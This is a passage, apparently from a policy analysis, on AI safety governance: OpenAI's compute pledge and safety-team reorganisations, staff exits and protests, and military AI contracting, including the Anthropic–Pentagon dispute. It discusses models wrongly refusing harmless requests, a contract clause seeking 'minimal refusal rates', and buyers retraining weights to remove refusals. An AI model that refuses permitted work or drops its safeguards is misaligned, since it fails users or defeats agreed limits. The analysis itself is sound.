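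The size of the pledge is just as unclear. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether the pledge meant 20 percent a year, 5 percent a year, or very little for three years and the rest in the fourth. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute a year by July 2023, and its use then doubled annually from 100 units to 800. It would use 1,500 units over the four years.

| Reading of the pledge | Units for alignment over four years | Share of all compute used |
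|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 80 | 5.3% |
| 5 units every year | 20 | 1.3% |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 20 | 1.3% |

All three readings fit the wording of the promise, but all require far less than a fifth of the compute a growing company uses. Under the last reading, OpenAI could keep its promise by acting in the final year, which ends in July 2027. It is fair to say that OpenAI failed to give the team what it had reason to expect. Whether OpenAI has broken the literal pledge depends on accounts it has not published.

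The pledge did not specify a unit of compute, a yearly schedule or which team was entitled to draw on it. It needed all three to settle the quarterly contest, so McGrew and Murati kept their discretion and the team had to keep lobbying.

### OpenAI's safety teams since then

The team that lost its compute was the first of several that OpenAI closed or rearranged.

| Team | What happened |
|---|---|
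| Superalignment | Dissolved in May 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | Closed in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned |
| Mission Alignment | Disbanded by February 2026, with its seven members moved to other teams |
| Safety Systems | Placed under the head of a combined research and safety group in July 2026 |
| Preparedness | Disbanded in July 2026, according to the Financial Times, though OpenAI denies it |

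Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* says the Mission Alignment team existed to promote the company's stated mission, so its closure removed an internal advocate but probably ended little technical research. The Next Web, which lists the first three closures as a pattern, calls the team the successor to Superalignment, though the two had rather different jobs.

The reorganization of OpenAI's safety teams in July 2026 may matter more. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) describes a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put the teams under Mia Glaese, who had been head of alignment and a vice president of research. Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems, left. Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster, release cycles had shortened, and coordinating safety work had become harder than ever. He wanted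 safety staff involved earlier in decisions about models and launches.

There is a sensible case for putting safety staff inside the research group. They can change how a model is trained, whereas a separate team may see it only when it is nearly finished and the launch date is set. But one manager now settles disputes between research and safety, and senior executives may hear only the compromise. Glaese's background in alignment makes that less worrying while she holds the job.

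The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had closed its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI denied this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Both accept that senior staff in existing teams now cover biology, cybersecurity and other areas separately. OpenAI says they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Nobody appears to have lost a job, so safety's share of staff may not have changed. But OpenAI may no longer have a group whose only task is to compare these risks and argue about them as a whole.

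Departures from OpenAI continued through the summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, who left after less than a year, and Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams. In October David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for major launches, resigned and said the company's culture was broken. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) summarises his argument that releasing products and fixing problems afterwards guarantees regular failures, which grow as systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

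These changes make it hard for safety staff to earn credibility with the people who rank requests, but they don't show that total safety spending fell. A company can spend more on safety while giving its safety specialists less say over that spending. OpenAI took on its heavy monitoring costs in August 2026, in the middle of the reorganisation.

### Leaving and speaking up

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. Members can leave, which he calls exit, or complain and try to change it, which he calls voice. Complaints carry more force when members could leave, but people who can leave easily may not bother to complain. Those who care most about quality often leave first, so the organisation loses the members most likely to change it.

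Staff objections sometimes work at OpenAI. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal messages to describe how staff prevailed over Greg Brockman, the president, after Kwon had shown them a draft post on AI policy in June 2026. The dispute was about the company's public position, and a change of wording is easier to concede than a block of chips.

Employees who speak up can also lose their jobs. OpenAI reportedly dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information. In their letter, they deny leaking to the press and say their contacts with outside safety groups were part of their work. They say an IT failure gave Wang access to an executive's email and that she reported it herself. This is one side of an employment dispute, and outsiders can't judge it. Whoever is right, cautious staff will contact outside evaluators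 less if they can't tell which contacts are allowed.

Resigning is sometimes the strongest protest an employee can make. Lawfare argues that researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 gave up perhaps their best chance to work on the problem they thought most important, so their departures should be taken as a warning. The argument is stronger for Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign the exit agreement when he believed refusing would cost him his equity, than for Jan Leike, who soon took a similar job at Anthropic. Leike gave up less, and he may simply have expected more support there.

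Anthropic is the largest test of what AI company staff can achieve by leaving. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI over safety concerns and founded Anthropic in 2021, according to Fortune (2024). In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied precautions to a model's capabilities. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework within three months, and Google DeepMind produced a comparable document the following spring. This order suggests that staff who leave to found a company can push rivals to match its safety policies. However, governments were asking for such policies at the same time, so Anthropic's example was not the only pressure on its rivals.

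Anthropic's founders also created another well-funded competitor. In the race models described earlier, an extra firm usually raises the risk, and Anthropic's launches now put pressure on OpenAI, which its founders left. Both effects may be large, but nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done if they had stayed.

When cautious staff leave one company for another, total risk could rise even if average caution stays the same. Suppose two companies each have nine people advising on a launch. One adviser wants no extra testing, the next wants one week, and so on up to eight weeks. Each company follows the middle opinion and waits four weeks. Then the three strictest advisers at the first company join the second. The middle opinion falls to 2.5 weeks at the first company and rises to 5.5 at the second. The average wait is still four weeks, but the first company launches three weeks before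 the second. If the first weeks of testing find the most serious faults, total risk has gone up.

This result is weaker because safety research published by former staff also helps their old employer, and because companies can hire replacements. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the risks of AGI had left by August 2024, but Wang returned in 2025. OpenAI lost experienced people and internal standing, which are slow to rebuild, but it did not run out of safety researchers.

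People who leave do not always move towards safety work. Lilian Weng, who ran OpenAI's safety systems before Heidecke, left to help found Thinking Machines Lab, a general AI company. Executives on the other side of the compute disputes also left, with Murati and McGrew announcing their departures on the same day in September 2024. Fortune (2024) reports lingering resentment over Murati's part in Altman's removal, though her spokesperson denied that management struggles had influenced her decision.

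On balance, departures of safety staff seem to have strengthened safety work at Anthropic and weakened the influence of safety staff at OpenAI. Their effect on the industry could be positive or negative. It would look better if most of those who left had joined outside evaluators, because that would not have added another competing developer.

### Protests against military customers

Staff have also used voice and exit against patrons. These disputes concern usage restrictions, not safety budgets.

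In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under Project Maven. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to stop, and around a dozen resigned. Google announced in June that it would not renew the contract, and a week later published principles that ruled out work on weapons. The employees were in a strong position because the contract was reportedly worth only millions of dollars to a company that earned more than $100 billion a year, and machine-learning researchers were scarce enough to make threats of resignation credible. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and in February 2025 Google dropped the weapons pledge from its principles.

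During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026, several hundred employees of Google and OpenAI signed a joint letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*. They asked their leaders to refuse, as Anthropic had, to let their AI be used for domestic mass surveillance or killing without human oversight. The letter addressed a weakness of the Maven protest. When staff persuade one company to refuse work, the customer can go to another, so a limit has to hold at several suppliers at once. OpenAI still signed an agreement for classified work within days, though it tightened the wording on surveillance after staff and the public criticized it. In April more than 500 Google employees asked their chief executive to turn down classified military work, but Google soon signed its own deal.

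Employees had less leverage in 2026 than in 2018, partly because military work had become a way into classified networks that rivals were trying to enter too. A company therefore gave up more by refusing it. Leaders had also just watched the government threaten a supplier that said no. Signing a letter also requires little of employees, and a chief executive who expects few of the signatories to resign can ignore it.

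### Boards, trusts and committees

Formal bodies are supposed to protect safety when its advocates are outnumbered. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. As Anthropic described it in 2023, a special class of shares lets the trustees choose a growing number of directors, eventually a majority of the board. But a large enough majority of other shareholders can change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent.

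A board majority can replace a chief executive, but that power is poorly suited to settling how many chips a safety team gets next quarter, and the trust's best-known decisions have been appointments of directors. The trustees also face a financial constraint that no charter can remove, because directors who hold back a model must still find the money for Anthropic's chip contracts. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders kept control through their own special shares when the company went public, the trust probably works best as a check that the founders are willing to accept.

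OpenAI's nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation in the restructuring of October 2025. The foundation appoints the for-profit company's directors and held about 26 percent of the company's shares at the time. Its Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, can halt a release. Terms agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California require directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide questions of safety and security.

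Formally, this arrangement is stronger than the one in 2023, because the committee can stop one model without dismissing anybody, and employees are less likely to revolt over a late launch than over the loss of a chief executive. But nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the arrangement began, and the foundation's wealth depends on the company's share price. A veto over releases also gives the committee little control over compute.

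The committee also has to know when to use its power, but it learns about a model largely from the managers who want to release it, unless staff or outside evaluators tell it something different. Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to this committee and two advisory bodies. They asked OpenAI to honour its promise to give outside evaluators employee-like access, and to write down how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

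## How military buyers and AI suppliers settle contract terms

The usage restrictions that employees petitioned about are contract terms, as are price, testing and access to data. A military buyer and an AI supplier both lose something if they can't agree, and the side that would lose less usually gets more of what it wants. The best-documented examples are the agreements the Pentagon signed with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025.

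### Prototype agreements

The Pentagon's award notices describe the prototype deals as other transaction agreements, which American law exempts from most of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for ordinary government purchases. Officials can sign these agreements faster, and the two sides can negotiate terms that the rulebook would otherwise set, such as who owns the data and software. Congress created this type of agreement partly to attract companies that would not accept the usual accounting and audit rules.

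A successful prototype can also lead straight to larger orders. If the Pentagon chose the supplier through a competition, it may buy the finished product without holding another. According to Poulson's *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records*, a memoir of this period by two founders of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit credits Lauren Dailey, a senior manager at Deloitte, with working out how to use these agreements to avoid the ordinary rules even for production.

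### Profit as a prize

The economist William Rogerson explained why the later orders matter in a 1989 article, *Profit Regulation of Defense Contractors and Prizes for Innovation*. The military wants better designs from contractors, but it can't write an enforceable contract for a good idea that nobody has had yet, only for producing a finished design. Rogerson argues that the Pentagon therefore rewards innovation by letting the winner of a design competition earn more than a normal profit on production. He estimated the size of this prize from how share prices moved when the Pentagon announced the winners of contracts for twelve major aerospace systems. The announcements would hardly have moved share prices if production earned only a normal profit.

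A military contract encourages AI suppliers to spend on safety if the buyer considers safety when choosing the winner. Suppose four equally matched suppliers compete for production orders that will bring the winner $400 million in profit. With a one-in-four chance of winning, each would spend up to $100 million to compete. If the Pentagon judges only speed and usefulness, spending $10 million on safety tests does not improve a supplier's chances. If it considers only models that have passed those tests, all four suppliers will pay for them because they cannot win otherwise.

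### Dividing the gain from a deal

The mathematician John Nash proposed a way to predict how two parties will divide the gain from a deal. In the simplest version, each side gets what it would have had without a deal, plus half the gain.

Suppose a model is worth 300 to a military buyer and costs the supplier 100 to provide. The supplier wants a safeguard, such as a ban on certain kinds of surveillance, that would reduce the model's value to the buyer by 30. A deal with the safeguard creates a surplus of 300 − 30 − 100 = 170. If the buyer's best alternative is worth 100 after paying for it, and the supplier's is worth nothing, the deal creates 70 more than the two sides would get without it. If they split this equally, each gains 35 and the price is 135.

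Now a rival improves its model, which raises the value of the buyer's alternative to 180. A deal with the safeguard would leave the two sides 10 worse off in total than walking away, so they reject it. They agree to a deal without the safeguard, which leaves them 20 better off. The supplier charges 110 and earns 10.

Finally, suppose the buyer can also make the supplier lose 60 if the talks fail, for example by telling its other contractors to stop using the supplier's product. The supplier's outside option is now −60. A deal without the safeguard now adds 80, because it also spares the supplier that loss. The supplier gets half of the 80, which leaves it at −60 + 40 = −20. It accepts a price of 80 for a model that costs 100 to provide, because refusing would cost it 60.

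| Buyer's alternative | Loss the buyer can threaten | Gain with the safeguard | Gain without it | Supplier's result without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 70 | 100 | 50 |
| 180 | 0 | −10 | 20 | 10 |
| 180 | 60 | 50 | 80 | −20 |

In the first row, both sides would be better off without the safeguard unless the supplier cares about it for its own sake. If the supplier would give up more than 30 to keep it, they can agree on a price low enough to make up for the buyer's loss. In the second row, no price would keep the safeguard in the contract. A supplier that would give up more than 20 to keep it has to turn down the contract, and one that cares less sells without it.

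In the third row, the threat makes a deal with the safeguard possible again, although the supplier would end at −35. A supplier that cares enough about the safeguard would accept this larger loss to keep it. In theory, then, a threat is more certain to reduce the supplier's profit than to remove the safeguard.

In practice, the two sides may have already agreed on a price when they argue about terms of use. If the price is fixed at 110, the buyer gets 160 from a model with the safeguard. It will accept that if its alternative is worth 100 and refuse if its alternative is worth 180. With the price fixed, a second supplier directly weakens the first one's ability to insist on the safeguard by improving the buyer's alternative.

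The threat also has to be credible. Excluding a good supplier usually hurts the buyer too, and a court may forbid it. If carrying out the threat would lower the buyer's outside option from 180 to 160, the supplier ends at −10 instead of −20.

### Hold-up on both sides

Under Nash's method, the terms depend only on what each side can still gain or lose, not on what it has already spent. This allows hold-up, a problem Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian analysed in 1978. A company whose investment is worth much less elsewhere may do better to concede than to leave, and companies that expect this invest less.

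A military supplier may skip worthwhile safety tests if it has to pay for them before agreeing on a price with the buyer. Suppose the supplier can spend 20 on tests that make its model worth 30 more to the buyer, a net gain of 10. If the two sides agree on a price only after the tests and split the added value equally, the supplier receives 15 for the 20 it spent, so it does not run the tests. The buyer could solve this problem by promising in advance to pay for them. Because this can happen even when both sides want more testing, too little testing does not prove that either is indifferent to safety.

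Rogerson's prize, the profit promised for a good design, faces the same danger. Once a contractor has produced the design, the Pentagon could save money by cutting that profit, and contractors who expected this would not compete as hard. The Pentagon is more tempted to do this when it has several suppliers. In the bargaining example, a better rival cuts the supplier's profit from 50 to 10. A supplier that had to spend 40 to adapt its model for classified networks would do so if it expected a profit of 50, but not if it expected 10.

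The buyer also invests in training staff, connecting the model to its data and building other software around it. Roughly half a year after talks with Anthropic broke down, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said about 90 percent of classified work had moved to other suppliers, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). He said relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, since the leading company can change from month to month.

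He also said that users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster than either. The Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court at the time, so his comparison is weak evidence about which model is better. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could achieve as much as four hours on government systems. The official's complaint was mostly about those systems, which did not let staff build AI agents or use AI in their email. It suggests that the value of an alternative supplier depends on the systems the buyer has built around the model as well as on the model.

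A military can switch AI developers more easily if another company's software sits between it and the model. Michael said that work on Maven, the military data system that Palantir runs, had moved to other models months before the rest. But this arrangement can leave the buyer dependent on the company in the middle. Palantir's share of defence revenue has grown faster than that of most comparable contractors, according to the Brennan Center for Justice's *The Business of Military AI*.

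The Pentagon can also protect itself by acquiring legal rights. In August 2025, a month after the four agreements, it issued guidance on intellectual property in AI programmes. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* says the aim is to secure the rights to use, maintain, repair and upgrade AI systems throughout their lives. With those rights, the Pentagon would not have to accept whatever price the original supplier set for an update.

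A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are the hardest thing to bargain over. An Anthropic official said in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that the company does not share its weights. A buyer with the weights could test the model much more thoroughly, but could also retrain it to stop refusing certain requests. Keeping the weights protects both a supplier's safeguards and its bargaining position, so outsiders can't easily tell which the supplier cares about more.

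### What the Pentagon agreed to buy

The CDAO announced in July 2025 that the four companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, noted that the Pentagon did not say which missions this work would support.

At first the Pentagon committed far less than the $200 million ceiling for each company. EnvZone's *AIQ Phase Secures $200M Defense Agreement to Build Next-Gen AI Capabilities* (2025) reproduces an award notice of 14 July for AIQ Phase LLC of San Francisco, presumably the name under which one of the four companies signed. The Pentagon obligated (legally committed) $1,999,998 at the time of the award, about 1 percent of the ceiling. The notice for OpenAI listed the same ceiling and initial commitment. If the other two agreements started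 in the same way, the Pentagon had committed about $8 million in total, compared with the $800 million suggested in headlines.

The sources also differ on the form and length of the agreements. The AIQ Phase notice describes a fixed-amount prototype due for completion in July 2026, while HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists the same agreement as lasting two years. DefenseScoop calls the four deals indefinite-quantity contracts, under which the government orders work as needed, but the award notices are better evidence on this point. A defence official would not tell DefenseScoop directly whether the Pentagon had made any awards under the deals so far.

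At the earlier estimate of $800,000 per person per year, $2 million would support two or three people, so the companies must have had other reasons to sign. Rogerson's theory suggests that one was the prospect of later business, and Biddle reports that the prototypes became the basis for the AI tools the Pentagon now uses on its classified networks. A company may also have wanted to help the armed forces or influence how they use AI, so the later business does not prove that profit was the main motive.

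The Pentagon improved its outside options by signing with four companies at once. It also had other options, since many staff could already use commercial models through an Army system and through AI built into the department's data platforms, according to the CDAO announcement. On classified networks, however, Anthropic had no competitor until early 2026. So although the Pentagon was dealing with the same companies, it was close to the second row of the table for ordinary office work and close to the first for classified work. In May 2026 it replaced Anthropic on those networks with seven suppliers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026), or eight by Senator Warren's count.

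Suppliers also knew the government could hurt them outside the contract. Albon notes that Donald Trump, during a public quarrel with Elon Musk earlier that summer, had threatened to cancel federal contracts with Musk's companies. xAI, one of those companies, still received its award, and nothing suggests the threat changed the award's terms. But a supplier with a lot of other government business could lose more than the contract under discussion in a dispute.

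### What the released files require

The Intercept obtained the contract files with the help of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a group that uses the law to press for more openness about AI. According to Biddle, the companies agreed to build tools that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses include logistics, intelligence, automated decisions and what the documents call warfighting.

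The two-way exchange of data in all four agreements could improve safety by letting suppliers correct faults that appear in military use and helping buyers avoid using models where the suppliers' tests show they perform badly. But suppliers may still not learn about particular operations. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an air strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. A supplier without that information can't easily tell whether its customer is respecting a usage restriction.

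On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and the Pentagon extended their agreement to classified networks. The amended version allows OpenAI engineers to work inside the armed forces, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations. This helps the company see how people use its system. It also makes it harder for either side to end the relationship, because the engineers learn about one customer's work and that customer's staff come to rely on them.

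OpenAI's amended agreement contains a section called "System Oversight", but the government blacked out every word of it. Biddle found no such section in the files for Google and xAI. This doesn't establish that those companies accepted less oversight, because The Intercept was comparing OpenAI's newer contract with their older ones and was still waiting for their agreements covering classified networks.

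Public statements about testing are vague too. When DefenseScoop asked the Pentagon how it had checked the four companies' models before making the awards, an official replied that the department would assess opportunities and risks during the prototype work and use "risk management practices" throughout. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's former AI centre, thought the official should have said that the department would work closely with the companies on testing. In his view, confidence in a model has to come from both the companies' own results and the government's tests.

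Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told DefenseScoop that proper testing usually takes much longer than the Pentagon took to arrange these awards. She accepted that some experimental projects do not need a full assessment first, but argued that this one did because the department had announced it would use the models for critical national security work. She also warned that if the military trains a model on sensitive data, an outsider may be able to recover some of that data from the model's answers.

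Testing during the prototype stage is reasonable if the Pentagon is willing to stop when it finds a problem. Stopping gets harder as more staff and software depend on the model. Hold-up theory therefore favours early testing for problems that could rule out a supplier, while the Pentagon can still switch to another cheaply.

### The disputed clause on refusals

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes the most controversial document in the files, a version of the contract numbered P00003, in which the Pentagon sought a special OpenAI model with "minimal refusal rates".

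OpenAI says it never agreed to this clause. According to its spokesperson, the document was an early draft from the Pentagon, which agreed to remove the wording after OpenAI rejected it. The Pentagon also denies that the clause was in the final contract.

Some evidence suggests that the file with the clause was the final contract rather than a draft. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the files it received was marked "draft". A separate document that both parties signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded version of P00003 that day. The government's lawyer at first confirmed that the file with the clause was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to look into it.

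An agency that releases hundreds of pages may well include the wrong version of one, and its lawyer may repeat the mistake. Both parties also have reason to deny the clause if it is real, OpenAI more than the Pentagon. OpenAI's own account confirms that the Pentagon proposed the wording, which is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted it. The evidence that OpenAI accepted it is much weaker, and the public record does not settle the question.

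A military buyer can ask for fewer refusals without wanting a dangerous model. Commercial models sometimes refuse harmless questions because the questions contain alarming words, and a military doctor who asks how to treat nerve gas poisoning needs an answer. But an overall refusal rate counts these mistakes together with the refusals that protect people.

Suppose staff send a model 1,000 requests, and the contract forbids 20 of them. The model correctly refuses those 20 and wrongly refuses 49 others, so its refusal rate is 6.9 percent. The supplier could cut the rate to 3 percent by correcting 39 of the 49 mistakes, which would make the model more useful and no less safe. But letting the model carry out the 20 forbidden requests would also lower the rate, to 4.9 percent, and would defeat the purpose of the restriction. A better clause would set separate targets for permitted and forbidden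 requests, and specify who decides which is which.

OpenAI says its signed agreement prohibits mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. These restrictions conflict with a demand for minimal refusals if the model has to enforce them. If they are only contract terms, a model that never refuses is consistent with the agreement as long as its users follow the terms.

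### Whether any of the money is for safety

Neither of Biddle's articles on the files mentions contract money earmarked for safety. So much of the files is blacked out that they do not show whether the Pentagon paid for safety work. More recent deals are even harder to judge. In July, Warren (2026) complained in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* that the Pentagon had released virtually no details of the contracts it announced in May.

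Even a complete copy of an agreement might not contain a safety budget. Under a fixed-amount agreement, the buyer pays an agreed sum for agreed results, whatever the work costs the supplier. If the Pentagon pays $10 million for a working prototype and the supplier spends $1 million on tests that the agreement does not require, the supplier's profit falls by $1 million. If the agreement instead repaid the supplier's costs, the Pentagon would bear most of that expense but have less protection against waste.

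The Pentagon could keep the fixed amount and still encourage testing by making a safety evaluation one of the results it pays for. The supplier would know in advance that it would recover the cost, which removes the hold-up problem. Outsiders would also learn something if the Pentagon published the price of the evaluation, even if it kept the findings secret.

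## The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic signed an agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025. Within eight months, it had lost the agreement in a dispute over terms of use and filed two lawsuits. The lawsuits use the name Department of War, which the Trump administration has given the Department of Defense. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the negotiation, drawing on both sides' emails and sworn statements.

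The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work, since March 2025. Its terms allowed some uses forbidden to ordinary customers, such as offensive cyber operations, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person making the decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the military used the model. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, while these limits were in force.

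### What each side wanted

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon proposed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff. It asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them and kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. That made it harder for the Pentagon to make an exception for Anthropic, because other suppliers could then have asked for one too.

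Amodei explained the two limits in emails to Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. For instance, officials can buy Americans' location records from data brokers, and a capable model could turn millions of these records into individual profiles. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not reliable enough when a mistake could kill people. Better models may become reliable enough to remove the objection about weapons, but they would strengthen the one about surveillance.

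The Pentagon mainly argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Thayer (2026) defends this view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backs the administration in the case. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or refuse its business, but objects to a supplier of essential technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

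The argument is strongest where the limits are vague. A missile defence system that fires at incoming warheads without waiting for a person might count as an autonomous weapon, and an officer under attack has no time to ask a supplier for its interpretation. Michael said in a sworn statement that Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. An exception that depends on a phone call is of little use in an emergency, though Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other role in operations.

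The Pentagon also worried about how Anthropic's terms would affect its other contractors. In a CNBC interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael complained that the terms prohibit weapons development and battlefield management, which many defence companies work on. These prohibitions go well beyond the two limits in the court order. He may have meant the terms for ordinary commercial customers, which a contractor would have to accept unless it negotiated its own.

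### The deadline

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers and that none of them would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence.

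The two threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treats its product as essential. The threat to compel supply also suggests the Pentagon was less satisfied with its alternatives than Hegseth claimed. Anthropic's alternative to a deal was to lose the business, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. He publicly refused the demand on 26 February.

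At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, 73 minutes before the deadline, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this ban would have stopped Amazon and Google, both military suppliers, from renting computers to Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute authorised it.

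Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here". Two days earlier, he had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security in the four-page memo that contained the Pentagon's whole case for the designation. A buyer who truly feared sabotage would be very unlikely to come so close to signing, but a buyer who has carried out a threat may well keep negotiating, because the supplier now has more to gain from settling.

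### OpenAI's agreement and the new suppliers

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks hours after Hegseth's order. The agreement's bans on mass domestic surveillance and on directing autonomous weapons sounded like the limits the Pentagon had just rejected.

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic wanted its two limits to hold even where the law allowed the use. The passages OpenAI published allowed the Pentagon to use the company's models for all lawful purposes. They barred the models from directing weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy already required human control. OpenAI could therefore say that it had kept its principles, and the Pentagon could say that no supplier had restricted a lawful operation.

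OpenAI also relied on technical measures. It said it would provide the models only through the cloud, with its own safety checks, and that staff with security clearances would stay involved. In a memo to employees that later leaked, Amodei called these checks "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor that had just taken Anthropic's customer, but the criticism is fair if the checks enforce nothing beyond existing law. OpenAI later negotiated tighter wording on surveillance, which narrowed the gap between the two companies' terms.

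In May the Pentagon announced agreements with the seven suppliers that replaced Anthropic on those networks, and an eighth soon joined them. With eight suppliers, the Pentagon loses little if one insists on a restriction, unless several insist on the same one. Replacing Claude still took time, and the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited by Freedom Bunker.

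### What each side could afford to lose

Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years. When Anthropic raised money in February 2026, it put its revenue at about $14 billion a year. At that rate, losing the agreement would have cost it at most 0.7 percent of its annual revenue. The sum mattered even less to the Pentagon, whose annual budget exceeds $800 billion.

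The designation threatened far more revenue than the contract was worth. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic feared losing 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026. Even $2 billion would be ten times the contract's ceiling. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the government's actions. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to another model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

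Anthropic made these forecasts while seeking relief in court, and it assumed that all of the government's measures would stay in force. Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March, less than a month after they began. Anthropic's revenue then grew quickly, and Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* notes that no court has confirmed the billions in lost business that the company claims. The designation did not cripple Anthropic, but sales might have grown faster without it.

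The Pentagon risked losing access to a good model. Its classified systems could have a gap until replacements worked, and contractors had to rebuild products that used Claude. It could also miss out on Anthropic's later models. By April, officials were talking to Anthropic about Mythos, a new model that is unusually good at finding security flaws, even though they had designated the company a risk. The National Security Agency was reportedly using the model.

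As in the earlier bargaining example, the threat put the supplier's profit at risk but did not remove the safeguard. Anthropic kept both its limits and accepted the risk of losing much more than the contract was worth.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic filed separate cases against the two designations on 9 March. The case in federal district court in California challenged the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a procurement law for sensitive military systems. The case in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, challenged the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

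| Question | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Does the law require hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Could it act before hearing Anthropic? | No | Yes, because the matter was urgent |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin held that this describes covert attacks, not open insistence on contract terms. She also found that Hegseth had not seriously considered milder measures, although the law required him to. The obvious one was to stop buying from Anthropic, which the Pentagon was free to do.

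Lin also ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. The two limits had been in force for two years without anyone calling the company a risk. Hegseth first threatened the designation after the dispute became public, and the government acted the day after Amodei's public refusal. In their announcements, Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's ideology and arrogance, and Michael wrote in his memo that the company's hostile manner in the press had increased the risk.

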